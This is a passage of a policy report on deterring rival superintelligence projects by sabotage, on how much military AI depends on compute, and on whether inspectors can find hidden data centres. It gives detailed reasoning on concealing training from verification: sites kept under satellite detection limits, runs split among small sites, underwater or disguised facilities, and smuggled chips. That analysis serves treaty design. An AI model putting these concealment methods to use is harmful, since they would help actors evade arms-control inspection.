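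The simplest version needs no treaty, since intelligence agencies and cyber forces already carry out sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that more stable versions would include verification and enforcement. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a similar threat enforces an agreed ban, with narrowly targeted airstrikes as the last resort.

MAIM and compute governance both rely on the same observable inputs, large data centres and their power supply. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, and a rival can attack it or cut off its electricity. If developers could train the best models on small, scattered computers, both policies would be much weaker.

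### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation. If enough of each side's weapons would survive a first strike, neither can attack without expecting devastation in return. Under MAIM, by contrast, a state attacks a research project before anyone has used the results against it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper in game theory, gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

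V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is a loss the attacker suffers either way. If we ignore I, a strike with a 10% chance of success makes sense only if the prize is worth at least nine times the damage from retaliation. More destructive weapons therefore make both sides more cautious. In the paper's model of an AI race, a state does not make a global catastrophe any less likely by waiting, so D drops out of the formula and fear of disaster gives neither side a reason to hold back.

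MAIM would add a deterrent to that race, but if rivals attack only the project, the deterrent would be weaker than nuclear retaliation. A project with a 50% chance of success is worth starting if the prize exceeds twice its cost. If the threat of sabotage cut that chance to 5%, the prize would have to exceed 20 times the cost. A government that expected success to let it dominate the world might still consider the project worthwhile. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND similarly objected that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try.

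Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence is the wrong standard. MAIM works by preemption, so it does not depend on surviving a first strike, or even on knowing who carried out the sabotage. It can also be useful without stopping every project. A state that expects sabotage must divert money from research to protection, and if it continues after repeated warnings, its rivals learn how determined it is.

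### Seeing a project in time

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this kind of standoff may emerge by default, but it would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects and sabotage them. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that each side could see the other's projects. He imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service. American spies conclude that it is racing towards superintelligence, and the United States sabotages a harmless project. Spies could also make the opposite mistake and miss a rival's better algorithm because its number of chips has not changed. Officials in two American administrations said that DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 had surprised them.

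Satellites and power records may reveal a large data centre, but a government would also have to know what the chips inside were doing. Arnold worries that a breakthrough could come faster than spies could confirm it. Each side might then strike early for fear that the other was about to. A spy with enough access to monitor a model might also be able to steal it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from an intelligence recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to act. They also point out that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, but that doesn't make MAIM more likely to work. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, because a state needs to be able to detect a violation before it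 can credibly threaten to punish one. States could rely on spying at first, but they would then be making their first threats when their information was worst.

### Stopping a project with copies and spare computers

Sabotage might delay a project without ending it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to an earlier version if someone corrupts the latest one. MIRI points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. Its analysis also describes war games in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither.

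Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that a company can rebuild a sabotaged data centre, move training elsewhere or divide it among several sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect MAIM to slow frontier AI for a while but do not see how it could stop progress in algorithms and chips. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a laboratory that lost two-thirds of its chips could regain its former training capability in a year with the remaining third.

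A finished model is even harder to destroy, since its developer can keep copies in many places. But running thousands of AI researchers at once takes a great many chips, so attacks on data centres could still slow an intelligence recursion.

A state can also steal a copy of its rival's model. A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, counted theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. If theft were easy, no state could expect a decisive lead, so states would have less reason to attack each other. But theft might not close the gap completely, because China would still have fewer chips to run a stolen American model.

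### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks's suggested trigger is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research entirely on their own. Laboratories are likely to approach that point gradually. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the crucial role of coding agents in AI engineering may already be an early stage of this process. A company could hand a little more of the work to AI each month without ever giving its government's rivals an obvious moment to act.

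Hendrycks and Khoja respond that vague threats can deter too. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas two governments could disagree for months about whether a laboratory's research was fully automated.

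MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. That would amount to compute governance enforced by threats. Rivals could detect a violation more easily, but they would have to threaten sabotage over a data centre that might only be doing ordinary commercial work.

### The risk of war

Sabotage could start the war it was meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if American officials believed this, they would not take a Chinese threat of sabotage seriously.

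Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better computer security could make MAIM more dangerous. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, MAIM would depend entirely on missiles, and a government might fire them at the wrong data centre because its rival had hidden the right one. But an unrestrained race also raises the risk of nuclear escalation, and they cannot say which risk is greater. Hendrycks and Khoja think the race is more dangerous. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's work, while MAIM would give it smaller steps to try first.

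In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay the American effort by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These figures are personal judgements, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is fairly plausible. They don't cover how long the standoff would last.

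In September 2025, five months before the war with Iran began, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear programme. Preemption clearly does not always stay limited, even when the target has no nuclear weapons. China has hundreds, which might make Washington and Beijing more careful but would make a failure of deterrence far worse.

### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

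The war has also made data centres military targets in practice. The day after the first American and Israeli strikes, Iran sent swarms of drones at American-owned data centres in the Gulf, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). More than six months later, damaged Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline. Amazon had told customers to move their data to other regions and had given no date for finishing repairs. Some customers lost data permanently, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*.

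In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*. Only Iran has claimed that the hub was destroyed. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026) that the Guards called the attack a response to American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant.

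Press coverage offers two explanations for Iran's choice of targets. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN story, describes the attacks as part of a strategy of inflicting economic pain that also included strikes on refineries and tourist attractions. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) emphasises that Washington had made the data centres dual-use by using them for its military. The magazine's publisher, the Quincy Institute, campaigns for a more restrained American foreign policy. Both motives could have applied, since the same data centre can serve banks and an army.

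These attacks are limited evidence for MAIM. They show that a much weaker country can use drones to put expensive data centres out of action for months. But Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, and it showed no sign of trying to stop a bid for superintelligence. Many of Amazon's customers could also move their work elsewhere, as a developer under attack might try to do.

### Military and civilian computing in one building

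Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker may strike a civilian building only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and the strike offers a definite military advantage. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive. A commercial data centre that runs targeting software could meet the first test. Hospitals and banks that rent servers there would then be at risk because of another customer they might not know about.

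Separate military data centres, such as France's Asgard, reduce that danger, but they also let an enemy identify which building matters most to the army. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares data centres that serve military AI with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. The US Army's plan to put commercial data centres on its bases combines the drawbacks of both arrangements. Civilian work would sit inside a military target, and a rival seeking to sabotage a company's AI project there would have to attack an American base. For supporters of MAIM, Delaney instead recommends remote sites, away from important military and civilian infrastructure.

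Other strategists want to make AI projects harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making America's AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would gain less from attacking it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint instead of threatening preventive war. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works only while data centres remain vulnerable. After the attacks in the Gulf, companies have good reason to spread their computers out and protect them better, whatever they think of superintelligence. Doing so would weaken the threat of sabotage and could make chips harder for inspectors to count.

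## Does military advantage depend on large amounts of computing power?

Counting, withholding or threatening to destroy chips restrains an army only if it needs them to fight well. That need varies widely by task. A developer can train a drone to find its own target on a single data-centre chip, while cyber units want the largest models anyone can build. Planning and intelligence fall in between, but the evidence there is thin because armed forces seldom publish how well their systems perform.

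### Autonomous weapons

A drone that picks out a vehicle relies on an image detector, a small program that marks objects in a picture. Take a detector that performs 30 billion operations per image. Training triples the work, as it does for a language model. If the developer has 100,000 labelled images and goes through them 300 times, the total is:

3 × 30 billion × 100,000 × 300 = 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP

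These numbers are illustrative, but a developer using them could plausibly build a working detector. One H100 running at the speed Meta sustained would finish the training in about two hours. The total is about one 37-millionth of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in Biden's revoked executive order.

Training these programs takes little computing power, even though developers train many versions before one works and small programs tend to use large chips inefficiently. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered, could complete a thousand training runs in five days, or in seven weeks at a tenth of the efficiency.

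Frontier models use far more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate listed by Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's figures. About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest, so others may have used more.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone image detector (illustrative) | 2.7 × 10^18 | 2 hours |
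| OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 5 years |
| The 70-billion-parameter language model in the earlier example | 6.3 × 10^24 | 500 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26 | 74,000 years |

Running the detector also takes little computing power. Processing 30 images a second requires 0.9 trillion operations per second, while Nvidia rates even the slowest module in its Jetson Orin family at about 20 trillion operations per second. A module from that family guided the Russian V2U drone that Ukrainian intelligence took apart.

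Guidance of this kind seems to make a large difference in Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised drones' hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about 130 drones for 100 hits, instead of nearly 670. Bondar also found that Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets so that the software will run on cheap chips. Even if the hit rates are optimistic, probably few other uses of compute have had so much military effect with so little computing power.

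More compute would not help these drone developers much. They need recent images of the enemy's vehicles, including camouflaged ones, and factories that can build drones by the million. Compute could matter more if armies want drones that interpret complicated scenes or coordinate in large swarms. Developers would then probably shrink a large model to run on the drone, so the weapon would depend on a large training run in another organisation's data centre.

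### Planning, intelligence and simulation

Planning assistants run on general-purpose models, which improve with scale. Whether a better model gives an army better plans is much less certain. No public study compares the decisions of headquarters that used stronger and weaker models in a real war. A staff can also gain little from a good model if it uses the model badly or too late.

Some analysts therefore think the speed of adoption matters more than the quality of the model. FPRI (2026), an American foreign policy institute, says the Pentagon's strategy rests on the premise that "the side that learns and fields the fastest wins". A commentary in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, includes the similar view that a rival who is better at putting AI to use can quickly cancel out a three-month lead in models. One official said the Pentagon had integrated a version of Google's Gemini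 within four days of its commercial release, but Courtney's account of software approvals suggests that such speed is unusual.

The amount of compute needed for intelligence work depends heavily on how an army does it. A fleet of 1,000 surveillance drones that each send back one image per second would produce about 86 million images a day. The detector in the earlier example could examine them all in under two hours on one H100. If analysts wanted a language model with 70 billion active parameters to describe every image, and each image counted as 1,000 tokens, the work would occupy at least 350 chips around the clock. If the detector first discarded the 99% of images that showed nothing of interest, the language model would need only four chips.

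An army short of chips would therefore tend to filter its material first, and would miss anything the filter wasn't built to detect. An army with plenty of chips could search everything, and search it again when analysts thought of a new question. This is an advantage, though nobody has publicly measured how much it is worth.

Simulation can use almost any amount of compute. A program can learn tactics by fighting itself in a simulated battle, which is roughly how OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, over the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Yet that whole effort used about 1,500 times less compute than 10^26 FLOP. The program could also practise under the game's exact rules, whereas war has no fixed rules, and a program that trains too long in a flawed simulator learns to exploit the flaws. Beyond some point, an army would gain more from test flights and captured equipment than from extra chips.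 Nuclear weapons design also requires a large computer, such as El Capitan, but mostly to solve physical equations, as it did long before modern AI.

### Cyber operations

The best public evidence that a military organisation wants the most powerful models comes from the National Security Agency (NSA). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported that the NSA was using Mythos despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. A New York Times investigation in August, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), reported that the agency was using Mythos "experimentally" to test the American military's networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A senior official who had recently left the government said that giving up Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". Another former official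 recalled that "panic set in" when the Pentagon realised what it had barred itself from using.

That month, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). These statements show that officials badly wanted the models, but not that Mythos has broken into a foreign network that human hackers could not have entered. Chinese hackers got into American communications, water and power systems in the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns during the Biden administration, well before Mythos existed.

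Tests confirm that the strongest models are better at cyber operations. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be well behind the best closed American models, although it was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations at its release.

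A weaker model can still do serious damage. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, published fixes for flaws in the Firefox browser before users had received them. The model reverse-engineered the fixes to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $1,000 buys 400 hours, and 1,000 chips could produce about 60 such attacks a day.

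A lead of a few months in AI is probably worth more in cyber operations than in military planning. The state that finds a security flaw first can fix it in its own systems and exploit it in a rival's, and hackers who get into a network may keep their access long after the rival's models have caught up.

### Getting the same ability with less compute

Developers can reduce the compute behind a given ability in several ways, all of which weaken a limit on training.

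Better algorithms are the most general way to reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues used an estimate that they cut it to a third each year, and evidence from 2026 is consistent with that rate. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP, many of them considerably less. backslashN (2026) quotes the statement in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, and calls this "really bad news" for treaties that rely on checking compute. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guesses that techniques from 2026 cut the compute needed to a third again, but that Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10^26 FLOP. If compute needs keep falling to a third each year, a developer could match GPT-6 Astra with 10^26 FLOP in about two years.

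The same FLOP total can also require different amounts of chip time. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, its figures count all operations equally, whether the chip works on long or short numbers. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may therefore need only half as many chip-hours to reach the same total.

Some developers would rather measure the model than the compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories set limits partly by pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, which a FLOP count misses. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan,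 Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures but thinks loss would need to be used alongside others. An inspector would also need access to the model to measure its loss, and the main attraction of counting chips is that it doesn't require this access.

Distillation copies ability more directly. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) considers it a major reason for China's progress. On Arena, a leaderboard in which people vote for the better of two answers, the gap between the top American and Chinese models fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7% in 2026. Elbaum wants AI companies to give the Pentagon exclusive use of breakthrough models for a time before anyone else can copy them.

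His example of cheap distillation is somewhat misleading. In 2023 Stanford researchers produced a capable assistant for $600, which Elbaum compares with $82,000 for training Meta's Llama. But the researchers started with Llama and trained it on answers from an OpenAI model, so the $600 came on top of the $82,000. In January 2025 DeepSeek similarly trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own R1 model, and the result beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. If each example was 5,000 tokens long and DeepSeek went through them twice, the training took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or six weeks on one H100. Alibaba had already used roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the original model.

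Distillation therefore takes little computing power for developers who follow the leaders, as long as someone else keeps doing large training runs. A limit on training military models would hardly affect distillation, but a limit on all training would, because there would eventually be no stronger model to copy.

An army can avoid even this work by downloading an open-weight model and adapting it, as Chinese military researchers did with Llama. Such a model is about as good as the best of a few months earlier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the delay by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American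 open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The delay shows no steady trend. Raschka found that the delay was 71 days when Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average at three months in 2025. In May 2026, it put the average for the year so far at four months.

These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 tests, found delays of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on tests with private ones. Developers can train models to do well on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Raschka notes that companies may also have stronger unreleased models. For cyber operations, AISI estimated in mid-2026 that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months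 for earlier open-weight models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found much the same for GLM-5.3. An army that can accept a delay of half a year can thus have a strong model without a large training run of its own.

An army can get more from a finished model by letting it run longer on each problem. In May 2025 DeepSeek updated R1 so that it wrote about 23,000 tokens per problem, up from 12,000, on a mathematics competition, and its accuracy rose from 70% to 87.5%. Some of the improvement came from further training. The longer answers still took only about four seconds per problem on one H100 chip.

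Repeated attempts can help even more when a computer can check the result. If a model has a 2% chance of building a working attack on a program, 100 independent attempts give it an 87% chance of at least one success, because 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87. The attacker can run each attack on a test machine to see whether it works. A planning staff could ask for 100 campaign plans, but it has no such test, so someone would still have to recognise the good one. Extra inference can therefore make up for a weaker model more easily in cyber operations than in planning.

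### Computing in wartime

Once a war starts, an army is likely to need chips for running models more than for training them. A frontier model takes months to train and test, so a short war could end before a new one was ready. New models would also matter in a longer war, such as the war with Iran, which has already lasted nine months. But an army can buy, copy or steal a finished model instead of training one, while the chips that run it cannot be copied. The most urgent updates, such as teaching a drone to recognise a new decoy, take very little compute.

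Demand for inference could rise steeply. Suppose an army wanted to run 100,000 agents around the clock, each writing 50 tokens per second with a model of 70 billion active parameters. If each chip ran at the speed Meta sustained in training, this would take 1,750 H100s. Agents also read a lot of text, and chips run less efficiently in inference than in training, so 17,500 is probably more realistic. A three-month training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 32,000 H100s. A government that ordered a laboratory to interrupt such a run could free enough chips for well over 100,000 agents.

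Civilian data centres serve as a wartime reserve of computing power, and the United States has a much larger reserve than China. Bogaart and colleagues report that, according to Epoch AI's records of chip imports, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If wartime inference affects the outcome of a war, China's shortage of chips would hurt it more than its lag of a few months in models suggests. But the US advantage would also depend on the data centres surviving, which the Iranian attacks in the Gulf have made less certain.

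A limit on military inference could not rely on a compute threshold like those for training, because answering a question never takes a single run of more than 10^26 FLOP. Negotiators would instead have to limit the capacity that an army keeps available, for example the number of chips in data centres connected to military networks. They could also require notice before an army took over civilian chips.

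Raw computing speed would be a poor unit for this limit. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If that continued, an army that kept replacing its chips under a fixed limit on speed could run about 1.8 times as many agents each year, or more than five times as many after three years. A better unit would be the number of tokens per second the chips can produce with an agreed reference model, though an army could still run more agents by using smaller models. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's highest estimate of how many agents could soon exist worldwide, nearly two billion, assumes that they run on cheap models.

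Governments would probably abandon such a limit soon after a major war began. It would be useful in the first days or weeks, while an army was still moving its work onto civilian chips and connecting them to classified networks. If that took only a day, the limit would be of little use.

### Testing Fujimoto and Benz's hypothesis

All this makes it unlikely that compute is a better indicator of danger in military AI than in AI generally, at least under the broad definition of military AI used by Fujimoto and Benz, who suspect that it is. An office chatbot at a headquarters may run on a model that took more than a million times as much compute to train as the detector that guides a drone to a person, yet the drone is plainly more dangerous. Few civilian industries group such different products together.

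A link between compute and military advantage is more plausible within a single kind of military AI, particularly cyber operations. But there is no obvious reason why compute should predict coding skill better for an army than for a software company. An army's own compute may also be a poor guide to what its models can do, because it can use models that others trained, as the NSA did with Mythos. Compute is probably most closely linked to the scale of operations, meaning how many agents an army can run and how much intelligence it can process, because each additional task takes additional chips.

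Fujimoto and Benz compare military AI with AI in general, so a fair test of their claim would pair each military task with a similar civilian one. Researchers could pair recognising tanks with recognising delivery vans, attacking a test network with repairing ordinary software, and planning a military campaign with planning disaster relief.

For each task, researchers would train models with 10^18 to 10^24 FLOP of compute, using the same data and methods and stopping where more compute no longer helped. They would then test each trained model with several inference budgets. Judges who did not know how much compute a model had used would score its skill and its dangerous errors, such as marking a civilian car as a tank. The largest run would take about 80 years on one H100 and cost about $1.7 million at a rental price of $2.50 an hour, which a national laboratory could afford.

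The researchers could then fit an equation to the scores for each task:

risk = a + b × log(training compute) + c × log(inference compute) + unexplained variation

If Fujimoto and Benz are right, the unexplained variation should account for a smaller share of the differences in risk on the military tasks than on the civilian ones. A large value of b would not be enough to show that they are right, because b measures only how much risk extra training compute adds on average.

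Treaty negotiators would need a further experiment, because a compute ceiling fails if someone can build a dangerous system with less compute than it allows. Researchers would set a dangerous level of ability for each task and ask skilled teams to reach it with as little compute as possible, using open-weight models, distillation and any published algorithm. If a team reached the level with a thousandth of the permitted compute, the ceiling would not work, however strong the correlation in the first experiment. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment every year or so as methods improved. They would also have to keep the most successful methods secret, since any army could use them, but a rival government might then doubt the results.

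## Can military computing be found and told apart from civilian computing?

A ceiling on military compute would restrain an army only if its rivals could find its chips and tell whether the military was using them. A large data centre is hard to hide because of its size. But inspectors cannot tell from the outside of the building whether the chips inside are being used to plan an air campaign or to recommend films, and the same chips can be used for both in one afternoon. An agreement could therefore fail even if inspectors knew where every data centre in the world was.

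### What a data centre looks like from outside

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large data centre needs a large power supply and a large cooling system. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including power for the rest of the server and the cooling, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts and 1,000 chips draw 1.4 megawatts.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts recognise data centres in satellite images. They look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. The fans also indicate how much power the site uses. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. The analysts then use a site's power to estimate how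 many chips it holds, assuming the chips are of the most likely type.

Analysts can also estimate the computing capacity of Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so Horinger has nearly 80,000.

By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI had located about 46% of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Intelligence agencies have better satellites, as well as spies and intercepted messages. But Epoch AI got many of its leads from company announcements and American building permits, and a government hiding a military site would publish neither.

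Small sites are much harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The table combines their account of what is visible, the power figure above, and the speed Meta sustained in training.

| Chips | Power | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP | Appearance if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
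| 100,000 | 140 MW | 29 days | Very large cooling plant and substation |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 9.5 months | Cooling towers unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 8 years | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 79 years | Fits in a 12-metre shipping container |

A site with 10,000 chips is near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect, yet in a year it could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for a very large training run. Detection will also get harder as computing needs less power. Scher and Thiergart (2025) report in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, a result that takes 14 megawatts today would take only about 0.6 megawatts in two years.

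Electricity records can help find data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night. But so do smelters, chemical plants and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. A government could also power a data centre off the public grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 chips.

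### How large a hidden cluster could be

Sales records put a rough upper limit on how much computing a government could hide. Analysts have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in one Epoch AI count to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace much of the rest with further work, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A single hidden cluster of that size is very unlikely, because the missing chips probably have many owners and the site would need more than a gigawatt of power.

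Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They caution that their 10-megawatt detection limit comes from one study using public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could in principle train AI on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. But large training runs need constant repairs, and satellites could watch the shipyards and cable-laying ships. It would be easier to disguise the data centre as an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff would not seem unusual. Satellites might have a better chance of spotting such a building once it was running, but by then they would have missed most of its construction.

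None of these studies estimates how soon a rival would notice a hidden site. The largest data centres take up to two years to build, and even free satellite images show land being cleared, so a rival might have more than a year's warning of a new one. A converted factory might give almost no warning. If it held 100,000 chips, it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month, probably before analysts had agreed on what the site was. With 10,000 chips it would need most of a year, which would give spies and whistleblowers more time.

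People may therefore be as important a source of evidence as satellites. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect intelligence agencies to watch for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes and for companies that look like fronts. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues offers whistleblowers protection and asylum. It also adopts the 1972 missile defence treaty's ban on interfering with the other side's satellites and other remote means of checking compliance.

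### Splitting a training run among small sites

A developer could also divide a large training run among sites too small to stand out, but the sites would have to keep exchanging results. Suppose ten sites, each with 1,000 chips, together train a model with 70 billion parameters. If each training step covers 16 million tokens, the chips finish a step in about 1.7 seconds. Sending the parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes, over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes nearly two minutes. If the sites exchanged them after every step, the chips would be idle more than 98% of the time.

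Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average the copies. If they did this every 500 steps, the chips would work for 14 minutes and then wait for about two, losing only 12% of their time. The copies diverge between exchanges, which makes the training somewhat less effective, but a government might accept that in return for secrecy.

Aarne and Petrie are unsure how well training across data centres will work, and they doubt that anyone will ever train a leading model on large numbers of home computers. An army wouldn't need to spread training that widely to hide it, since ten buildings that each need as much cooling as a hospital would be enough to escape most satellite searches.

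More sites give a rival more chances to find one. If each of ten sites had a 10% chance of discovery within a year, and the chances were independent, the rival would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). But finding one might not lead the rival to the other nine.

### Smuggled chips

Sales records are least reliable where smugglers have operated. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers only chips that entered China, not computing that Chinese companies rented abroad.

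Epoch AI's estimate combines two methods. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers. The largest case involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom American prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators catch about a quarter of all smuggling. The second method multiplies the number of dealers inside China by the number of chips each seems to sell. The medians were 530,000 for the first method and 700,000 for the second. The methods aren't fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both.

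Trade figures also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

There is much less evidence of who ends up with the chips. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by the Washington research organisation C4ADS, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for about $1.7 million, while obscuring ties to military and intelligence bodies. That number is tiny compared with 660,000 and far too small to train a frontier model, but it is enough for some military purposes, such as training a drone's image detector, which takes far less computing.

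For a treaty, the width of Epoch AI's range matters more than its midpoint. The high estimate is 1.3 million H100-equivalents above the low one, and a hidden cluster of 10,000 would be less than 1% of that difference. Chinese law does not forbid reselling these chips inside the country, so a military supplier could buy them from an ordinary dealer.

### Registries and location checks

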